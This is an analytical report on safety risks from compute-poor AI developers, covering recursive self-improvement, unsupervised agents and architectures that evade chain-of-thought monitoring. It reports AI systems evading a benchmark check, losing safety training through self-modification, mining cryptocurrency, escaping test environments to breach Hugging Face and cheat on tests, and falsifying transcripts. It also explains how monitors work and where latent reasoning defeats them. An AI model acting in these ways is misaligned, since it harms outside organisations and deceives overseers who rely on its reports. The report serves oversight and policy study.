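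Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. For any product the system creates after an observer stops learning, it will eventually create another that the observer finds harder to predict. Passing a safety test today may therefore be weak evidence about what the system produces later.

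The argument works against a single test before release, but less well against continuous testing. The same definition requires the products to be learnable, so an observer who keeps watching should get better at predicting them. Unpredictable products also aren't necessarily harmful. The real incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite mostly involve personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. These incidents show that autonomous agents can fail, but they are weak evidence about open-ended search. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It found that some agents that change through experience lost part of their safety training as they accumulated memories.

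### Audits and safety tests

Supporters can reply that an archive makes these methods unusually easy to audit. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every agent and every change to its code, and this record showed how the agent with the perfect score had evaded the check. An auditor who finds a dangerous feature can trace it to the agent where it first appeared and remove every descendant of that agent.

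Sheth and colleagues object that open-ended systems are hard to trace, because small changes have cascading effects and a repeated run may produce a different result. This objection is strongest for systems that evolve along with their environment. When a system produces programs, the record shows exactly what changed, though it may not show why a change mattered. The amount of code is a bigger practical problem. In the experiment by Oved and colleagues, each combination of task and method produced 8,000 programs. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve mostly relied on charts and summaries because a single program could exceed 1,000 lines.

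Developers can also include safety in the evaluation, so that selection favours safe candidates. But the search can exploit a safety score like any other test, and the check for false reports was a test of this kind. A separate check that can only reject candidates gives the search less to optimise. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada use a second agent to inspect each program that passes evaluation, and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. Restricting which parts of the code can change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files.

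No safety check catches every unsafe candidate, and more are likely to get through in a larger search. If 5% of 8,000 candidates are unsafe and the check misses 1% of those, about four get through. If the flaw also raises their scores, the search will breed from them. A final test that the developer never uses during the search would catch some of these.

Running safety tests on only the final product would be cheap, but the other agents would already have run code during the search. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. Testing the other agents too would cost much more. About 40 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new agents could still edit code, and running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If a safety test cost the same, testing all 40 would add $14,000 to the $22,000 run, so a developer with a fixed budget would have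 to cut its search by about 40%.

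## AI systems that do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems also design the experiments, data and training methods that produce the next model. Start-ups such as Mirendil and Discovery Loop are working on this, as are the leading laboratories. The attraction for a developer short of compute is that better algorithms need no extra chips.

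### The self-improvement loop

The two main inputs to AI research are labour (the people or AI systems that have ideas, write code and interpret results) and compute for experiments. Together they produce better algorithms. If AI systems do the labour, better algorithms let the same chips run more of those systems, which speeds up the next round of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the process as

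rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is labour, and F combines K and L into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

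Suppose AI systems do all the labour and experiments never run short, so that research effort grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of research input then eventually doubles efficiency r times, where

r = λ / (1 − φ).

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, because each doubling of the AI workforce more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and so more than doubles the workforce again. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. The table uses illustrative values, with λ at 0.6 and the first doubling taking 12 months.

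| φ | r | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 13.8 months | 20 years |
| 0.4 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. If r is 1.5, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so it must become inaccurate before then.

Automating research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI could keep speeding up its own progress, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. This feedback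 loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the data are poor and the figure has been rising.

### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

If the number of chips is fixed, a growing AI workforce has to share the same compute for experiments. How much the extra workers achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

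For example, if labour and compute have equal weight, multiplying labour alone by 100 raises research effort 35-fold when σ is 2.58, but less than twofold when σ is 0.5. At the lower σ, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1. A fixed team of human researchers would then also make ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, uses records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

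Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, since researchers need bigger experiments to test ideas for bigger models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This method gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

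Both estimates rest on 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

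Researchers at Forethought are more confident that the loop can accelerate. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past rates of algorithmic progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They consider two obstacles: training a model from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing power. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both training runs and experiments, so the same chips could do more and more of them.

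Whitfill and Wu's model suggests a limit to this. An algorithm that halves the cost of an experiment also makes the final training run twice as powerful, so the experiments have to represent a bigger model, and the number that can be run near full size stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models, and whether AI researchers will get better at these predictions.

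Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far the process would go. Their model starts when AI takes over all AI research, and its results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, on r, and on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. However, both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates of the returns to research, so they are not independent evidence.

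A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), adds research tasks that only people can do and lets AI progress shrink their share. It leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it cannot settle this dispute.

### A developer with one 200th of the research compute

The covert project in *AI 2040* has about one two-hundredth of the approved developers' research compute. The table shows its research effort relative to theirs if labour and compute have equal weight and both sides have equally good algorithms.

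| Who does the research | Labour replaces compute easily (σ = 2.58) | Labour cannot replace compute (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| As many human researchers as the leader has | 34% | 0.5% |
| AI systems running on the developer's own chips | 0.5% | 0.5% |

While people do the research, a state with excellent scientists and few chips might manage a third of the leader's research effort or almost none of it, depending on which estimate of σ is right. But AI systems that do research need chips to run. A developer with one 200th of the leader's chips can run only one 200th as many of them, so its effort is 0.5% of the leader's whichever estimate is right. Automation thus removes the advantage it might have had from plentiful human talent.

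If λ is 0.6, the small developer would take 200^0.6, or about 24, times as long as the leader to make the same improvements. The factor is less than 200 because the leader's much larger workforce duplicates more work. A doubling that takes the leader a year would take the small developer about 24 years. With r above 1, its progress would still accelerate, but from a very slow start. If Forethought's arguments are right, a hidden project could in principle begin an intelligence explosion without adding chips. It would still fall far behind a leader doing the same thing, so this matters mainly if a treaty holds the leader back or the project finds a much better algorithm.

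A developer with much less compute than the leader could run as many useful experiments if it scaled them to its own, smaller models. Suppose the leader spends a third as much compute on experiments as on training, and that experiments a thousandth of full size give reliable results. The leader can then run about 333 useful experiments for each large training run. A developer with one 200th of the compute could run fewer than two of that size. If its models were also 200 times smaller, though, it could run 333 and, with enough researchers, improve its models about as fast as the leader improves its own. However, such small experiments could easily lead it to underrate a method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

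### How well AI chooses experiments

Since experiments are scarce, a good researcher learns a lot from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

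Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding system and limits as the models. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, and a human expert's cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

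AI may be worse at research than these results make it look. Opus 5.5 got to good solutions sooner, but its final scores were only about 14% higher, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. None of the 540 sampled submissions by various models contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the lack of novelty may have more to do with 40-hour tasks than with AI.

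The tasks also come with a clear score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to choose between paired AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77%.

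Even so, an AI system that gets more from each experiment could be especially useful to a developer with few chips. Whether it narrows the gap with the leader depends on which system each can use. The table assumes that the leader starts with 200 times as much research compute and uses Opus 5.5.

| Who chooses the small developer's experiments | Efficiency relative to the best human attempts | Effective gap |
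|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 200 times |
| Leading human experts | 1.00 | 460 times |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 780 times |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 1,020 times |

GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are the strongest models in the study that anyone can download. The figures for individual models are uncertain, and finishing sooner through an efficiency gain on one chip is not quite the same as having more chips. Even so, the small developer can clearly at best keep the gap from growing, and only by using the leader's own model. A start-up could rent that model, though the largest laboratories forbid customers to use their models for this kind of work. A covert project could hardly send its research plans to an American company. The leader may also have better models that it has not released.

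The small developer gains more in absolute terms if it is short of experts. At current rates of improvement, GLM 5.3 is only about six months behind Opus 5.5 on this benchmark, and the developer doesn't have to recruit it. But its work is not free. In the Opus 5.5 attempts, about $100 of the $282 went to the H100 and most of the rest went to running the AI systems. A project that runs everything on its own hardware must divide its chips between the AI researchers and their experiments.

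The same results make acceleration look more likely overall. When Jaffe and Sherburn added them to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, provided AI directed all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop was self-sustaining in only the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because they assume skill on a single chip grows at the same rate as skill in a large laboratory.

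### How self-improvement can weaken safety training

A developer in a hurry might let the loop run with few checks. Shao and colleagues tested how agents' safety changes when the agents modify themselves to do ordinary work better. The agents changed their weights, stored memories, tools or the sequence of steps they followed. In most tests, nobody attacked the agents or gave them harmful examples while they were changing.

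An agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming problems and recorded the strategies that helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4% when it could consult its notes. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Another experiment used an automated search to find the best sequence of steps for routine coding. The winning sequence made three attempts and then settled on one answer. This seemingly harmless sequence cut refusals of malicious requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. Its final step favoured detailed, complete answers, even to requests for malware.

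The decline was sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden. Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It learned that refunds earn good ratings, and by round 60 its behaviour had collapsed. Occasional tests would reveal a gradual decline, but a sudden one could happen between tests.

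Simple remedies helped only partly. When the agent with the programming notes was told to treat them as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and the agents did coding or customer service, not AI research. They mostly show agents becoming more willing to follow bad instructions or chase good ratings, and they don't show agents acquiring dangerous aims. But the programming agent's work was close to what an AI researcher does, and through ordinary practice it stopped refusing nearly half of the requests it had previously refused.

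Cheating in experiments is a more direct problem for automated research, because a false result can shape the next model. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to examine every attempt and checked the cases it flagged by hand. They found no cheating in Opus 5.5's final submissions, but found it in 6% of GLM 5.3's, or about three of 48. Among all invalid submissions, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. They credit the low rates partly to careful instructions and task design. A developer that used a weaker model and skipped the audit would probably build on more false results without noticing.

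### Drift over many generations

Small risks can add up when each generation of AI systems builds the next. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended behaviour, which never returns once lost. The chance that the behaviour survives 20 generations is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the chance that it survives 50 is about 36%. Nobody has measured the true probability, and it may not stay constant. If it fell by one percentage point with each generation, because more capable systems were harder to direct, the chance of the behaviour surviving 20 generations would be about 8%.

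Testing can slow this decline if the developer rejects a faulty generation and returns to the previous one. If tests catch 90% of faulty generations, the probability after 20 generations rises from 0.67 to 0.96. Repair also helps. Without such tests, if a developer had a 20% chance in each generation of finding and fixing an existing fault, the probability would level off at about 0.91.

Both calculations assume that the tests stay reliable while the systems change. That is unlikely if each generation writes the tests for the next, since a faulty generation could then weaken the checks on its successors. A system that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. A test that cannot detect a certain kind of fault will miss it however often the developer repeats the test. If all the faults were of that kind, the probability would return to 0.67.

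Multiplying the probabilities may be too pessimistic, because generations built in the same way probably share weaknesses and so aren't independent risks. In the extreme case, the method either preserves the intended behaviour every time or fails the first time. The probability of preserving it would then stay at 0.98 for any number of generations, and a thorough test of the first generation would be more useful than brief tests of all 20.

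A fast loop might also leave too little time for testing. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI cannot yet build its successors without human involvement but might be able to soon. He had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

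A wait of this kind matters more as the loop gets faster. Anthropic's two-week wait adds less than a quarter to a two-month cycle but triples a one-week cycle. Twenty generations would take at least 280 days with that wait, and at least 3.3 to 4.9 years with the one Amodei recommended. The wait is useful only if people spend it testing the model.

Commercial rivalry makes longer waits risky. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited 90 days with each model while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

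A developer far behind the leader would lose little by waiting 14 days, because it would have so few chips that each generation would take a long time anyway. Thorough testing would slow it down more, because the tests would use chips it needed for experiments. If the developer were a covert project, no regulator could check whether it had waited.

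## Autonomous agents with little supervision

Agents built on language models can run experiments, change code and manage computers for hours at a time. Most developers still put checks on them, such as having a person approve risky actions or read the record of a run afterwards. Removing those checks requires no scientific discovery, so it is the easiest of the four routes for a developer short of staff, time and money.

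### What each removed check saves

Agents that often need a person's approval before acting can run only during that person's working hours, which at 40 hours a week is at most 24% of the time. Without this requirement, the same agents could do about four times as much work. The extra running time matters to a developer with few chips, although it could use them for other jobs while the agents wait.

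Dropping code review frees up the programmers who understand the system best, who are often a small developer's scarcest staff. Giving agents broad permissions also saves engineering work, because someone has to build and maintain sealed test environments, and an agent without internet access can't download software it needs.

Checking agents' results afterwards doesn't delay them, but it can require a great deal of reading. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on training an agent model called ROME, describes building and validating training data for agents by hand as prohibitively expensive. Alibaba instead had AI agents produce and check most of the data, and experts inspected a sample. The collection contained 76,000 tasks and records of agents' work, totalling 30 billion words and word fragments. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 working years to read it all.

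For a rough comparison of costs, suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents around the clock and each takes one action a minute, for a total of 1.44 million actions a day. If each agent occupies a whole H100 at $2 an hour, running them costs $48,000 a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an action and is paid $50 an hour, having people check every action costs $600,000 a day. If a second model does the checking instead, using a tenth of the agents' compute and passing one action in 1,000 to a person, checking costs $5,400 a day.

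| Oversight | Staff time per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every action | 12,000 hours | $600,000 |
| A second model checks every action, a person checks those it flags | 12 hours | $5,400 |
| None | 0 | $0 |

Checking everything by hand would take 1,500 people and cost more than twelve times as much as the agents. Replacing those people with monitoring software achieves almost all of the possible saving, and removing the software as well saves only another $5,400. On these assumptions, a developer has a strong reason to end human approval but only a weak reason to end monitoring.

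### Fewer and weaker agents

A developer with few chips can run only a few agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of cybersecurity experiments. If a leader runs 20,000 agents, a developer with one 200th of its compute could run 100.

A developer far behind the leader would often have weaker agents too, because it would probably depend on open-weight models. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once every 1,000 steps on average finishes a 500-step task 61% of the time. If it makes one every 200 steps, it finishes only 8% of the time, and the developer wastes most of the compute on failed runs.

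Human checks are therefore more useful when the agents are weak, since catching a mistake early avoids wasted work later. A developer with few chips might do best to drop human approval for routine actions and keep it for experiments that use a lot of compute. Full autonomy suits the leader better, because its agents need less correction.

### Incidents at Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic

*Let It Flow* also describes agents doing things nobody had asked for. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, and they coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics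 chips to mining, though its tasks required neither.

The team attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning. Matching the times shows which runs were responsible but does not explain why the agent acted as it did. Alibaba later added training examples in which agents handle security risks properly. The first warning came from the firewall, not from the measurements the researchers used to monitor training. A small laboratory without a cloud company's security systems might have noticed only that training was slow.

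The best-documented incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online, exchanged messages, and entered the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased research model did most of this.

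Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI found that cheating had become more frequent during an earlier training run, which had rewarded it.

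People could hardly have checked each action during the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed about 147 hours to check them, more than twice as long as the attack lasted.

OpenAI already had software to monitor chains of thought, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff had also seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious it was. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies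 say*.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, three Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had not broken out of the test environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, although the models had been told it was not. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

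Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. The earliest case was in April, about three months before the review, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. The company acknowledges that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Reading a small sample would probably not have been enough. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had a 4% chance of finding one of them. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs, which at ten minutes each is more than four years' work for one person. Anthropic identified all three incidents by the day after it began looking, so software must have done most of the reading.

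Other evidence involves the leaders too. OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests, as Stanciuc reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026).

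The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, after its AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

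Poorly supervised agents are therefore a danger at leading developers as well as at those behind them. The best-documented incidents happened at two of the leaders, whose agents were strong and numerous enough to cause serious trouble. But the leaders may be overrepresented in the record, because they had the means to investigate and chose to publish. Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it searched for them, so the lack of similar reports from small developers is weak evidence that they have had none.

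### Safety practices at smaller and leading developers

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
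| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- | yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | no |
| xAI | F | D- | F | no |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | no |
| Mistral | F | F | F | no |

The four highest grades went to the four companies with the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. But a lack of resources can't explain all the low grades, because xAI, now part of SpaceX, had more than 600,000 H100e, and Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies. The experts relied heavily on public documents, so companies that publish little may look worse than they are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey all received a D- or an F.

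The difference is smaller in the index category most relevant here, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, including how companies monitor and control their own systems internally. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

Chinese developers also publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. Neither comparison includes a developer as far behind as a small start-up or a covert project, so any conclusion about those is an extrapolation.

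Such a developer could afford some of the leaders' safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Writing better instructions costs very little. The developer could also have a second copy of its model monitor the first, though a weak model would miss more problems than a strong one, and both copies might miss the same ones.

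Security staff are harder to replace. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an agent's work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, about a tenth of the 43 people at Discovery Loop. Investigating an alert takes more people, and the records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, apparently to mislead the test's automatic scoring.

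Outside testing has mostly covered the largest companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. However, a company could withdraw from the review without METR disclosing it. A small developer could also hire outside testers, unless its project were covert.

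A developer that finds a problem must also be willing to act on it. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A similar delay might end a small company's chances of catching up, so the company would be tempted to fix the immediate fault and continue training. Without outside testers or an enforceable duty to report, people outside the company might not find out.

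A covert project has one strong reason to contain its agents, because an escape could expose it. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. A project that feared discovery might disconnect its computers from the internet. That would protect outsiders better than most of the leaders' safeguards, but it would not protect the project from its own agents. In July, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters.

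## Architectures that current safety tools cannot read

Investigators could reconstruct much of the July attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents reasoned and exchanged messages in words. A developer using a different architecture might have no such record. Some designs do most of their reasoning in numbers that people can't read directly, and others have an internal structure that existing tools weren't designed for.

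### What each safety method assumes

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model reasons in words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why transformers often have to do this. A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves up the stack. The model can send the result of a late layer back to an early one only by writing a word and then reading it. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of computation in a row before it has to write something. On hard tasks, it uses the written words as working memory.

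This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the words, although they usually can, because models learn to write from human text. It also doesn't apply to tasks that a model can do without writing. Models often write out their reasoning on those tasks anyway, which lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking chain of thought on such a task is weak evidence of safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures both legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer). A model that reasons partly in numbers rather than words could write clear text with poor coverage.

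To interpret a model, researchers need to know its internal structure and have tools that fit it. A probe, for example, is trained to recognise a concept from labelled examples of one model's internal numbers, so a developer that trains a new model must usually train new probes. If the developer also changes the architecture, the parts a tool examines may no longer exist. Many tools trace attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each word with earlier ones, but some newer designs have no attention.

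Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture, provided the system doesn't change much after the test. But testers also rely on the model's written reasoning to interpret the results. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reasoning can show whether a model recognised the test, remembered the answers or failed because of a software bug. An architecture without written reasoning would make those problems harder to notice.

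### Reasoning in vectors

At each step, an ordinary language model produces a vector (a list of numbers), converts it into a word or word fragment, and uses the result as its next input. Coconut, a method that Meta researchers published in December 2024, skips the conversion during reasoning and feeds the vector straight back into the model. CODI, a later method, does much the same.

A vector can hold far more information than a word. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers often use for these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, so each entry it writes carries at most about 16 bits. Its vectors have 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number a vector could carry up to 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much, though a model would probably use only a small part of that.

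*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares CODI and Coconut with written reasoning. On arithmetic problems, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights got 59.4% right when it wrote out its reasoning, using about 30 words and word fragments per problem. It got 56.0% right with CODI in about 13 steps, 35.7% with Coconut in about 10, and 30.1% when it answered immediately. CODI could appeal to a developer with few chips because it more than halves the number of steps with only a small loss of accuracy.

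One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples shows the same reasoning in both forms. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the question is how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small answered correctly. To read its vectors, they compared each one with the vectors for the entries in the model's vocabulary. The table shows the relevant numbers among the three closest matches.

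| Step in words | Vectors | Relevant numbers among the closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3 = 30 | first and second | 3 and 10, then 30 |
| – | third | none |
| 5 × 8 = 40 | fourth and fifth | 5 and 8, then 40 |
| 30 + 40 = 70 | sixth and seventh | 30, then 70 |

The closest matches also included irrelevant entries, such as 44 for the fifth vector. A reader who didn't know the solution would have to work out which numbers mattered and how the model had combined them.

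In 2025, Geiping and colleagues extended wordless reasoning in another way, with a method called recurrent depth. Their model has 3.5 billion weights in eight layers, and runs the middle four repeatedly, typically 32 times, before it produces each word. This amounts to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation in a row without writing anything. The model can still reason in words, but needs to do so less often. The method saves memory more than computation, because each repetition takes about as much computation as running four new layers.

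### Other alternatives to the standard transformer

Small recursive models take repetition much further. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has 27 million weights. It scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a system must infer the rule behind a coloured grid puzzle from a few examples. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung followed it with the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights, about 1/400,000 as many as Kimi K3. It scored 45% on the same test and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

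The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a provisional answer and a scratchpad of internal numbers. In each cycle, a two-layer network updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer. Over 48 cycles, this adds up to 672 sequential layers of computation. People can read each provisional answer but not the scratchpad.

These models are still far from helping a developer overtake anyone. They solve only the kinds of puzzle they trained on and can't hold a conversation. Large language models have since scored far higher on both tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, measured 32% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It also found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well with the same training procedure, so the unusual architecture contributed little to the score.

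State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size summary that they update after each word. The update rule depends on the word, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. RWKV, another recurrent network, works similarly. Both restrict the update to a form that a computer can calculate for many words in parallel, so carrying the summary forward doesn't provide the long chains of computation that recurrent depth does. These models should still need to write out their reasoning on hard problems, and they mainly make interpretability harder.

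A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Chinese researchers published in 2025, keeps only the partly completed text between passes, so a monitor can read every draft. But the model can fill in the answer before the reasoning that appears to support it. Other diffusion models refine vectors and convert them into words only at the end, so a monitor could not read their drafts.

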